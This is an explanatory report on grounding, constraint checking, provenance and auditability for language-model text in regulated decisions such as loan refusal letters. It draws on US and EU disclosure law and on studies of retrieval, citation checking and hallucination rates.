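# Grounding, constraint checking, provenance and auditability: controls on language model outputs in regulated decisions

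## What regulated decisions require of text written by a language model

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use large language models to draft decisions about people and the letters that give the reasons for them. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by continuing the text it receives. Its prose is fluent even when its statements are wrong, but the law often requires the reasons for these decisions to be correct, specific and open to challenge.

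Proposals to deal with the problem usually draw on four controls. Grounding means basing each statement on an identified source and checking that the source supports it. Constraint checking means testing a text against stated rules about its form, values or logic. Provenance means recording which sources, processes, versions and people produced the text. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct, test and challenge a decision from the organisation's records.

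### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again. In the notation of Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for these systems, the model defines $P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$, the probability of token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these terms:

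$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

Nothing in this procedure looks up a fact. Suppose a model with a loan applicant's file in its input is writing to the applicant and has reached the words "your debt payments come to". A good model will usually put most of the probability on the figure in the file. But a wrong figure would be just as grammatical, and if it has some probability, the software will sometimes pick it. The model can also cite a rule that doesn't exist. Lenders' letters often mention a minimum time in a job, so a sentence citing such a rule is a plausible continuation even if this lender has no such rule. Further training makes these errors rarer and teaches models to hedge or decline in some cases, but they still generate text one token at a time.

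Chaturvedi and colleagues contrast a language model with a database, which returns nothing when it holds no matching record. They object to the model's tone as much as its errors, because it may hedge on a well-supported claim and assert an unsupported one, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which claims have support. They define a hallucination as fluent output that lacks support in the model's input, in any documents retrieved for it, or in the world.

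A claim is a single statement in a generated text that someone can check on its own. It is unsupported if the supplied sources do not back it, whether or not it is true. For example, if a letter tells an applicant that her savings are too small but her file contains nothing about savings, the claim is unsupported even if she has no savings. This narrower idea suits regulated decisions better because a lender can test a claim against its own records without first finding out the truth about the applicant.

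In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues think that better models will not eliminate hallucination, and they cite two mathematical results. The first is that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear in that text only once. The second is that every computable language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Neither result helps much in predicting errors in a loan letter. The first concerns facts that a model recalls from training, but an applicant's income is normally in the file and not in the training text. The second doesn't establish how often such inputs occur in practice. How often a model misreports a file it has been given therefore has to be measured, and Chaturvedi and colleagues concede that hallucination rates fall from one release to the next. But a lender that sends 100,000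 refusal letters a year would still misinform 1,000 people if one letter in a hundred contained a false claim.

### Decision, process and explanation

The decision is the outcome, such as a bank refusing a loan or an agency stopping a benefit. The process is what led to it, including the data, the scoring model, the policy rules and any person who reviewed the case. The explanation is the text the affected person receives.

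The soundness of a decision is separate from the accuracy of the letter explaining it. The two are easy to confuse in a small office, where one loan officer may read the file, decide and sign the letter. In automated lending, a statistical model may score the application, and a language model that had no part in the scoring may write the letter afterwards. The letter can then give false reasons for a sound refusal, or accurately describe a process that applied an unlawful rule. The most awkward case is a letter that lists true facts about the applicant that played no part in the refusal. Comparing that letter with the applicant's file does not reveal the error, because the letter is wrong about the process and not about the applicant.

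*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, distinguishes five kinds of explainability. Process explainability covers the steps taken and the roles of people and AI in them. Design explainability covers a model's purpose and training, and data explainability covers the data behind it. Model explainability requires an account of the inner mechanisms that caused a particular output, which nobody can yet give in full for large language models. Rationale explainability requires only the main factors that drove the outcome. The firm argues that US credit law requires only rationale explainability, and that a human loan officer could not supply the equivalent of model explainability either, because she does not know exactly how much her view of the economy weighed against her doubts about the applicant's side business.

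This seems right as a reading of what the law asks, but it leaves open where a truthful rationale is to come from. Debevoise itself warns that a language model's explanation of why it produced an output is almost certainly inaccurate. A lender that decides with a scoring model whose factors are known can calculate which factors counted most and give them to whoever writes the letter. There is no such list of scored factors when a language model makes the decision, and the model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence.

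### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, govern letters refusing credit. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, lists the required contents of a refusal notice. The notice must be in writing, identify the action and the lender, and contain either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant has a right to them. If the applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30 days.

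Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation, a lender must state the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It does not comply by citing its internal standards or policies, or by telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on this section. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor, for example the age of a car, even when the applicant will not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence"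 is enough. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also describes how a lender can find the reasons. For each factor, it can compare the applicant's points with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then disclose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. It can instead use the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Because the principal reasons are calculated from the scoring system, a language model cannot work them out from the application alone.

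Many lenders combine scoring with human judgement. The CFPB requires the reasons they give for refusing a loan to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passed the score and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from that person's review, even if the score covered the same factors. If the score fell between pass and fail and a person then refused the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. A lender that had enough data to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason just because some other item was missing.

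The CFPB also issued guidance on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. Both circulars have been withdrawn, the earlier one in May 2025. Regulation B and its commentary remain in effect, and their duty of accuracy has no exception for complex models.

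In the European Union, the main source of case law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the leading case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information the firm gave her suggested very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that she could not afford €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but not just to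 hand over an algorithm. If the organisation claims that the material is a trade secret, it must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The American commentary and the European ruling both use the word "actually", so a reason does not satisfy either one merely because it is plausible or would have justified the same outcome.

These GDPR rights concern decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court made it harder for lenders to avoid them by having an employee sign off. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A court in Wiesbaden has since applied this line of cases to a consumer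 with a score of 85.96% whose loan application failed. It found that SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weighting behind the score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Article 86 applies only where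 EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most in cases that the GDPR does not cover, such as those where a person really makes the decision with a model's help.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers nothing. The European Commission gave member states this reading during the negotiations, in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). In practice, then, the right begins on 2 December 2027. Even after that, the Act applies to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August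 2030 in any case. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged may therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, though it must still comply with the GDPR.

Benefit claimants in the United States have an older protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a welfare recipient timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to contest them, before it cuts off aid. Under federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a notice of an adverse decision must give the specific reasons and, unlike a lender's notice under Regulation B, cite the specific regulations that support the action. A language model that invents a citation therefore corrupts a required part of the Medicaid notice, one that the claimant needs for an appeal.

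### An invented refusal letter

In an invented case, a loan applicant has a monthly income of 5,000 and monthly debt payments of 2,350, so her debt ratio is 2,350 / 5,000 = 47%. The lender's policy is to refuse applicants with a ratio above 43% unless their savings cover six months of payments, which for her is 6 × 2,350 = 14,100. The file does not record her savings. A scoring model refused the application, mainly because of her short credit history, and a language model then wrote the refusal letter.

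| Subject | In the letter | In the lender's records |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 52% | 47% |
| Late payments | Three | One |
| Employment rule | Applicants need two years with one employer | No such rule |
| Reason for refusal | The debt ratio | Mainly a short credit history |
| Credit history | No mention | The main factor in the refusal |

The wrong ratio may matter even though 52% and 47% are both above the 43% limit, because the lender's policy allows an exception for savings. Nobody can tell from the file whether that exception applies.

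Suppose an employee corrects the ratio to 47%, changes three late payments to one and deletes the employment rule. The remaining text agrees with the applicant's file but still gives the wrong reason. It would fail the standard in Regulation B's commentary because it omits the principal factor behind the score. It would also mislead the applicant. She might spend a year reducing her monthly payments by 200, to 2,150, which is exactly 43% of her income, and then reapply with a credit history that is still short.

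For this letter, grounding requires a source in the lender's records that supports each claim. Constraint checking requires the letter's figures, citations and conclusions to be consistent with arithmetic and the lender's actual policy. Provenance requires a record of where each statement came from. Auditability requires records from which an outsider could discover that credit history caused the refusal.

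## Grounding: tying each claim to a source

Grounding ties a claim to an identified source, such as a line in an applicant's file or a paragraph of the lender's policy. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the test that much later work follows. Given a claim *s* and a passage *P*, the test is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". If the credit report lists one late payment, a reader will agree that according to the report the applicant has one, but not that she has three.

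The system has to supply the supporting passage along with the claim. Even if a document in the bank's archive might support a claim, the claim is not grounded until someone identifies that document. The claim also has to make sense by itself. A checker can't assess "it exceeds our limit" without first using the surrounding text to restore the missing words. The test allows simple reasoning. Rashkin and colleagues derive a musician's age from his date of birth and the release date of his album. Similarly, an applicant's debt ratio of 47% is grounded in a recorded income of 5,000 and payments of 2,350, even if that percentage appears nowhere in her file.

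At first, trained annotators applied the test by hand. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used it to audit four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a trained model. Since 2024 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has asked research teams to build systems that cite sources sentence by sentence. By 2026 some researchers were asking for an exact quotation to support every claim.

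### How grounding differs from truth, relevance and completeness

A grounded claim can be false, because the test doesn't check whether the source is correct or current. Suppose the letter cites the lender's previous policy, which set the limit at 40%. The claim that the lender refuses applicants above 40% is fully grounded, but it is wrong because the limit is now 43%. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error by a legal research tool. The tool cited a real decision that no court had overturned, but relied on that decision's account of an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

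Magesh and colleagues therefore call a legal answer grounded only if it cites law that governs the question. Computer scientists usually mean only that the text follows the documents supplied. The narrower meaning is more useful for building a checker, since software can compare a letter with a policy. But then someone at the lender has to make sure the policy is current.

A true claim can also lack grounding. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three models assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. On a simplified two-way scale, the models' judgments matched human reviewers' in 90–98% of cases. But a checker found support in the trial reports for only 60–65% of the models' answers and explanations. The checker normally received only five passages for each item, which may explain some of the shortfall.

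Evidence can be relevant to a claim without being sufficient to support it. The page that lists the applicant's debts is relevant to a claim about her debt ratio, but it cannot support the claim without her income. *VeriGraph* (2026) therefore has its judge record relevance and sufficiency separately. A grounded claim can also be irrelevant to the reader's question. For example, the date of the application is in the file, but it does not explain the refusal.

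Completeness can only be judged for the letter as a whole, because testing its claims one by one cannot reveal an omission, such as the applicant's short credit history.

### Retrieving passages and citing them

The usual way to ground a model's answers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The software searches policy manuals, regulations and medical guidelines for these passages, but it can look up the applicant's own data directly by application number.

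The software first splits each document into passages. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built for a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer. Each passage has about 400 tokens and shares 64 of them with its neighbour. The overlap makes a boundary less likely to separate a rule from its exception. If the lender's 43% limit and its exception for savings fell into different passages, a search might return only the limit, and the letter would then cite a real passage for a misleading statement.

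The software then searches the passages in two ways. Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It is good at finding a section number or a product code. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how closely the lists match. It can find a passage about "monthly obligations as a share of income" when the query is "debt ratio".

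Vollmer and colleagues combine the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. If a passage $d$ has rank $r_1$ in one list and $r_2$ in the other, its score is

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{60+r_1}+\frac{1}{60+r_2}$$

A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317. It ranks above a passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which scores about 0.0307.

The gain from combining keyword and embedding search can be small. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, used a weighted average of the two search scores to find evidence for 166 scientific claims. They report that keyword search alone ranked a correct sentence first for 81 claims, embedding search alone for 92, and the best mixture for 93. However, each search covered only one abstract, and keyword search may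 contribute more in a long manual full of section numbers.

A slower model then reranks the leading passages, reading each one together with the query. Vollmer and colleagues rerank the top 20 and pass the best five to the language model. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, gave participants a reference pipeline with the same design on a larger scale. It fuses two searches of 1,000 passages each, reranks the results and keeps 100. In the oral cancer pipeline, recall at five passages was 92%, so for roughly one question in twelve the model still did not receive the passage it needed.

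The software gives the model the selected passages, each with a label, and instructs it to cite a label after each statement. For the refusal letter, the labels might be "application", "credit report", "policy" and "scoring record". The software can then reject any label that it did not supply. Without such a restriction, models sometimes invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems had probably never existed. Some systems add citations only after writing the text, so a cited source may support a claim without having influenced it.

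Finally, the system needs a way to abstain when nothing supports an answer. One method is to ask a model, before it drafts anything, whether the passages are sufficient. *The RAT* (2026) includes a yes-or-no prompt for this. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, one search engine declined to answer 22.7% of 1,450 queries, while the other three declined fewer than 0.5%. Regulation B requires a lender to send a letter, but the lender can leave out a claim that lacks support. Since the applicant's file contains nothing about savings, the model should write nothing about them, and the software should have an employee check whether the exception applies.

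### Outdated sources

Standard retrieval has particular trouble with superseded documents. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a lender amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. On a test of documents with several versions, *VersionRAG* (2025) reports 58% accuracy for standard retrieval and 90% for a system that tracks versions.

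*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how outdated guidance affects a model's answers. It used 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document. Supplying one outdated document made 30% of a Llama model's correct answers wrong, and 37% of a Qwen model's. With an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A lender's internal policy is a harder case, because the model was probably never trained on the current version and so has no correct answer to abandon.

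Ahmed and colleagues also tested a remedy on 50 of the reversals. Giving the models the relevant dates had only a modest effect. But when the input stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A lender should therefore store an end date with each policy passage or remove withdrawn policies from the collection.

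### Splitting a draft into claims and checking them

The model can get citations wrong as well as figures, so grounding also needs a separate check of the draft. The check first splits the text into claims, because a single verdict of "partly supported" on a whole sentence would not show an employee which claim to correct. For example, the sentence "Your debt ratio of 52% and your three late payments do not meet our standards" contains one claim about the ratio, one about the payments and one about the standards.

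*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) gives rules for splitting a draft into claims. Each claim must make sense alone and keep its negations, quantities, dates and qualifiers, because "may refuse" and "will refuse" are different claims. The model that splits the draft doesn't see the sources, so it cannot adjust a claim to fit them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) also requires claims to be copied word for word from the draft, since a paraphrase might correct an error that the check should find.

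Current models split text into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 of these claims. Only one claim misstated the original text, and another 13 needed more context to make sense. The larger risk is losing the connections between claims. If two applicants share a name, a letter might take an income from one file and late payments from the other. Each claim would have a source, but the letter as a whole would match neither applicant. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that scores based on separate claims or sentences miss this kind of error. Using an application number instead of a name in each claim would prevent it.

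The checker then compares each claim with the passage it cites. In the study by Liang and colleagues, it returns "supported", "contradicted", "not found" or "out of scope", with a quotation from the source and a one-sentence reason. The claim of a 52% ratio is contradicted by the file, which provides the figures needed to correct it. The claim about two years with one employer is not found in the policy, so the software should drop it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives its judge an additional verdict for conflicting sources. If one credit report lists one late payment and another lists three, the software should show the disagreement to a person rather than settle it by counting documents.

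Automatic repair has had modest results. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a program that checks the evidence labels, names, numbers and claim types that a model declares in a fixed format. One round of repair raised the share of claims that passed from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet's share rose only because its repaired texts made fewer claims, and they contained 0.47 fewer verified claims on average. These are pass rates for a strict format, not error rates in the prose.

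The method in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each claim and removes those below a threshold set using labelled examples. The score depends on how similar the retrieved passages are to the question and to the claim. This may catch a claim on a subject the sources never mention, but it is poorly suited to catching a single wrong figure, because "a debt ratio of 52%" is about as similar to the passages as "a debt ratio of 47%".

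### Kinds of checker

| Checker | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation match | A quotation that is absent from the source | A real quotation that does not support the claim |
| Trained entailment model | A claim that contradicts a passage or goes beyond it | Valid support spread over several passages |
| Language model as judge | Errors that appear only after combining passages | A gap in the evidence that the judge's general knowledge fills |

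Exact matching is a simple and reliable way to check that a quotation is real, but a real quotation may support little of the claim it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a verbatim quotation from a guideline for each claim. Claude-opus-5 attached real quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For the best model, the fully supported share was 78.3%. In a typical failure, the model wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks. In other claims, models changed "should" to "must" or extended advice to a wider group of patients. Most of the evidence missing from claude-opus-5's quotations was in the sections it had read. When a second model searched those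 sections, the supported share rose to 85.1%.

An entailment model is a classifier, usually much smaller than a chat model, trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. These models tend to be strict. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested one on claims that needed several pieces of evidence from web sources cited in Wikipedia. Of the claims the model approved, 96.5% were valid, but it approved only 53.3% of all valid claims (its recall). A lender using it would have to review many correct statements by hand.

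Language models acting as judges make the opposite error more often. In the same study, GPT-4o received sets of science facts with a necessary fact removed. It recognised that the evidence was insufficient in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 79.4% for the entailment model. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the Wikipedia claims, where it is less likely to be able to fill the gap from general knowledge. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter. But a judge model might still accept the invented employment rule in the refusal letter because many lenders have such a rule.

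In a test by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, three small language models acting as judges scored between 0.64 and 0.79, while an entailment model scored 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over three verdicts. But the comparison is unfair to the entailment model. The researchers rescaled its scores for support and contradiction to add up to 1, and recorded "not enough evidence" only if both were below 0.52, and therefore above 0.48. Half of the claims belonged in this category. The entailment model also saw one sentence at a time, while the judges saw five together. Training a checker to combine sentences can reduce this second disadvantage. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checker trained this way that matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

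Judges can also be compared with people, though people disagree too. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that GPT-4o and human assessors chose the same one of three support levels 56% of the time. Another person who reassessed a sample that included many disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original assessors. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, measured a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 for GPT-5 Mini against human labels, which means that nearly one in five of its approvals was wrong if those labels are correct.

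### Measuring grounding

Three measures are in common use:

$$\text{unsupported-claim rate}=\frac{\text{claims that the supplied sources do not support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their own citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that help to support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Liu and colleagues apply recall and precision to sentences, but the formulas work equally well for claims. Suppose the refusal letter makes seven claims, with these citations:

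| Claim in the letter | Citation | Supported by the lender's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income is 5,000 | Application | Yes |
| Monthly debt payments are 2,350 | Credit report | Yes |
| The debt ratio is 52% | Application, credit report | No |
| The limit is 43% | None | Yes |
| There were three late payments | Credit report | No |
| Applicants need two years with one employer | Policy | No |
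| The debt ratio caused the refusal | None | No |

The records don't support four of the seven claims, so the unsupported-claim rate is 57%. The other three are supported, but the one about the limit has no citation, so citation recall is 2/7, or 29%. Only two of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 33%. Magesh and colleagues treat a wrong citation as worse than a missing one because it makes the claim look supported by a source that doesn't support it.

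If an employee corrects the ratio to 47%, recall rises to 3/7 and precision to 4/6. Both citations for the ratio now count as relevant, although neither document supports it alone. Under the rule of Gao and colleagues, a citation is irrelevant only if it cannot support the claim alone and the remaining citations can.

The checker can reject the last claim in the table only if it receives the scoring record. If it receives only the application, credit report and policy, it might accept the debt ratio as the reason for refusal, because 47% is above the limit. The scores also do not measure usefulness. Deleting all four unsupported claims would reduce the unsupported-claim rate to zero, but the refusal letter would then contain no reason.

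Studies score partly supported sentences differently, which complicates comparisons between them. Thakur and colleagues give these sentences half credit, while Lawrie and colleagues give them none. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported and one uncited, its recall is 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. The stricter method suits a refusal letter better, because a partly supported sentence still contains something the records do not support.

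The unit of counting makes an even larger difference. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the probability that a text of $n$ claims contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 4% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a 20-claim text contains at least one unsupported claim is $1-0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. To keep that chance down to 1% for a 20-claim letter, a lender would need no more than about 0.05% of claims to be unsupported, or one in 2,000.

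Errors in real letters are unlikely to be independent, since one missed policy passage can spoil several claims at once. A 4% error rate among claims would affect only 4% of letters if every faulty letter were wrong throughout, but 80% if no letter had more than one error. A lender therefore has to count faulty letters directly, as well as faulty claims. Vollmer and colleagues mark a whole answer as hallucinated if any part of it is, while Liang and colleagues judge each item separately, so their published rates are not directly comparable.

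## How far grounding reduces unsupported claims

The fairest way to measure the effect of grounding is to run one model on the same questions with and without sources. Few studies do this. Many compare a product that retrieves documents with a different model that doesn't, so the results also reflect differences between the models. Others test only the system with sources, so they measure the errors that remain but not the reduction.

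### One model, with and without a guideline

Vollmer and colleagues had five models answer 50 questions on a German oral cancer guideline, both from training alone and with five passages from the guideline. Of the questions, 22 were about facts, 17 about the strength of a recommendation, and 11 about a clinical decision or advice on a described case. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 compared every answer with a reference answer that specialists had drawn from the guideline. It flagged an answer as hallucinated if any claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included invented details.

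| Model | Flagged answers, no retrieval | Flagged answers, retrieval | Change in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) | Grounded citation, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 | 59% |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% | 4% | +0.30 | 89% |

Across all five models, the number of flagged answers fell from 106 to 10 out of 250 (42% to 4%). This only approximates the drop in unsupported claims, because the judge had the reference answer but not the retrieved passages and could approve a true claim that none of the passages supported.

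The citation figures are calculated from the retrieval logs, without a judge, and measure how often a model cited a part of the guideline that was among the passages it received. Without retrieval, the figure had to be 0% because there were no passages to cite. A high figure means that readers can trace answers to the guideline, but not that the cited passages support the claims.

The study's weak point is its blinding. Vollmer and colleagues deleted all citations before three surgeons rated the answers, to hide which ones came from retrieval. When asked to guess, the surgeons were still right 98.5% of the time, so their ratings could reflect what they expected of a system with access to the guideline. Length may have helped them guess, since answers with retrieval averaged 264 words and the others 484.

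The automated judge received no information about which model had written an answer or whether that model had used retrieval. But Vollmer and colleagues validated the judge against the same surgeons. Its accuracy scores were within one point of the surgeons' scores for 95.7% of answers. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement would also occur if the judge shared the surgeons' bias.

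The absolute rates are unstable too. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline and in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 assistant that had it. The judge later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later figures as replacing the earlier ones, but the size of the gap suggests that the 42% depends heavily on how strictly someone applies the definition.

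The direction of the effect is more certain. Hallucination fell in all five models, and the reduction remained after adjusting for answer length. The rate fell from 32% to 1% on 25 new questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline, which covers a jaw disease. However, all of these results rely on the same judge.

The evidence that strong models gain little accuracy is mixed. On the 50 questions, DeepSeek and GPT-5 already scored above 4 out of 5 without the guideline, which left little room for improvement, and their gains were not statistically significant. But on the 25 new questions, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64.

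Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of biomedical studies by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that answered 60% of questions correctly without retrieval would answer about 67% correctly with it. This gain is not directly comparable with a tenfold fall in hallucination, because a model can often choose the right answer from training alone and still add a false detail when it explains the answer.

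A lender needs the applicant's file to draft a refusal letter, so the 4% that remained with the guideline in place is the more useful figure for lenders.

### The cost of requiring an exact quotation

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested a stricter form of grounding. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised cancer, patients whose cancer had spread, both groups or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". In one condition they gave only this label, and in the other they also had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract, which software checked was there word for word. Each model labelled every trial three times in each condition.

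| Model | Usable labels, without and with quotation | Accuracy, without and with quotation | Quotations judged to support the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2%, 84.3% | 78.5%, 77.5% | 74–79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3%, 92.8% | 93.0%, 91.0% | 48–59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0%, 94.5% | 78.5%, 72.5% | 67–74% |

The requirement reduced coverage, the share of runs that produced a usable label, by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The models returned "unclear" more often, and Gemini also produced more output in the wrong format. Majority-vote accuracy over the three runs fell for all three models, but the drop was statistically significant only for Claude.

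When the models gave a quotation, it was exact about 97–99% of the time. The published range of 83–91% is lower because it counts all runs, including those in which the model abstained and had nothing to quote. But a second model that saw only the label and the quotation judged the quotation sufficient to support the label in only 48–79% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. Gemini was the most accurate of the three models, but its quotations gave the weakest support for its labels. It also tended to choose different quotations from one run to the next, which would be awkward for an auditor who reran a case to check the reasons.

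Some of these errors result from the study's design. The correct labels came from people who could consult the full articles, but the models had only the abstracts. A trial may admit both groups of patients even though its abstract mentions only one. Most of the remaining errors were of this type, so a model that reported the abstract faithfully could still be marked wrong.

The support check was useful as a filter. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the labels that a judge considered supported, Claude's score rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, on a 0-to-1 scale that weights each category equally. But only about 45–70% of runs would have an accepted label, depending on the models, and a person would have to review the rest. A lender could do the same by sending a letter automatically only if every quotation passes the check.

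### Accurate answers without support

The study of clinical trials by Liang and colleagues, in which a checker found support for only 60–65% of the models' answers, has no condition without sources, so it can't show how much grounding reduces unsupported claims. For GPT-5, the gap between accuracy and support was widest on the overall risk of bias. Its verdicts matched the human reviewers' on every trial when reduced to a two-way scale, yet the checker found support for only about 63% of them. (The headline accuracy of 90–98% omits two of the five areas of bias, where agreement was about 80%.)

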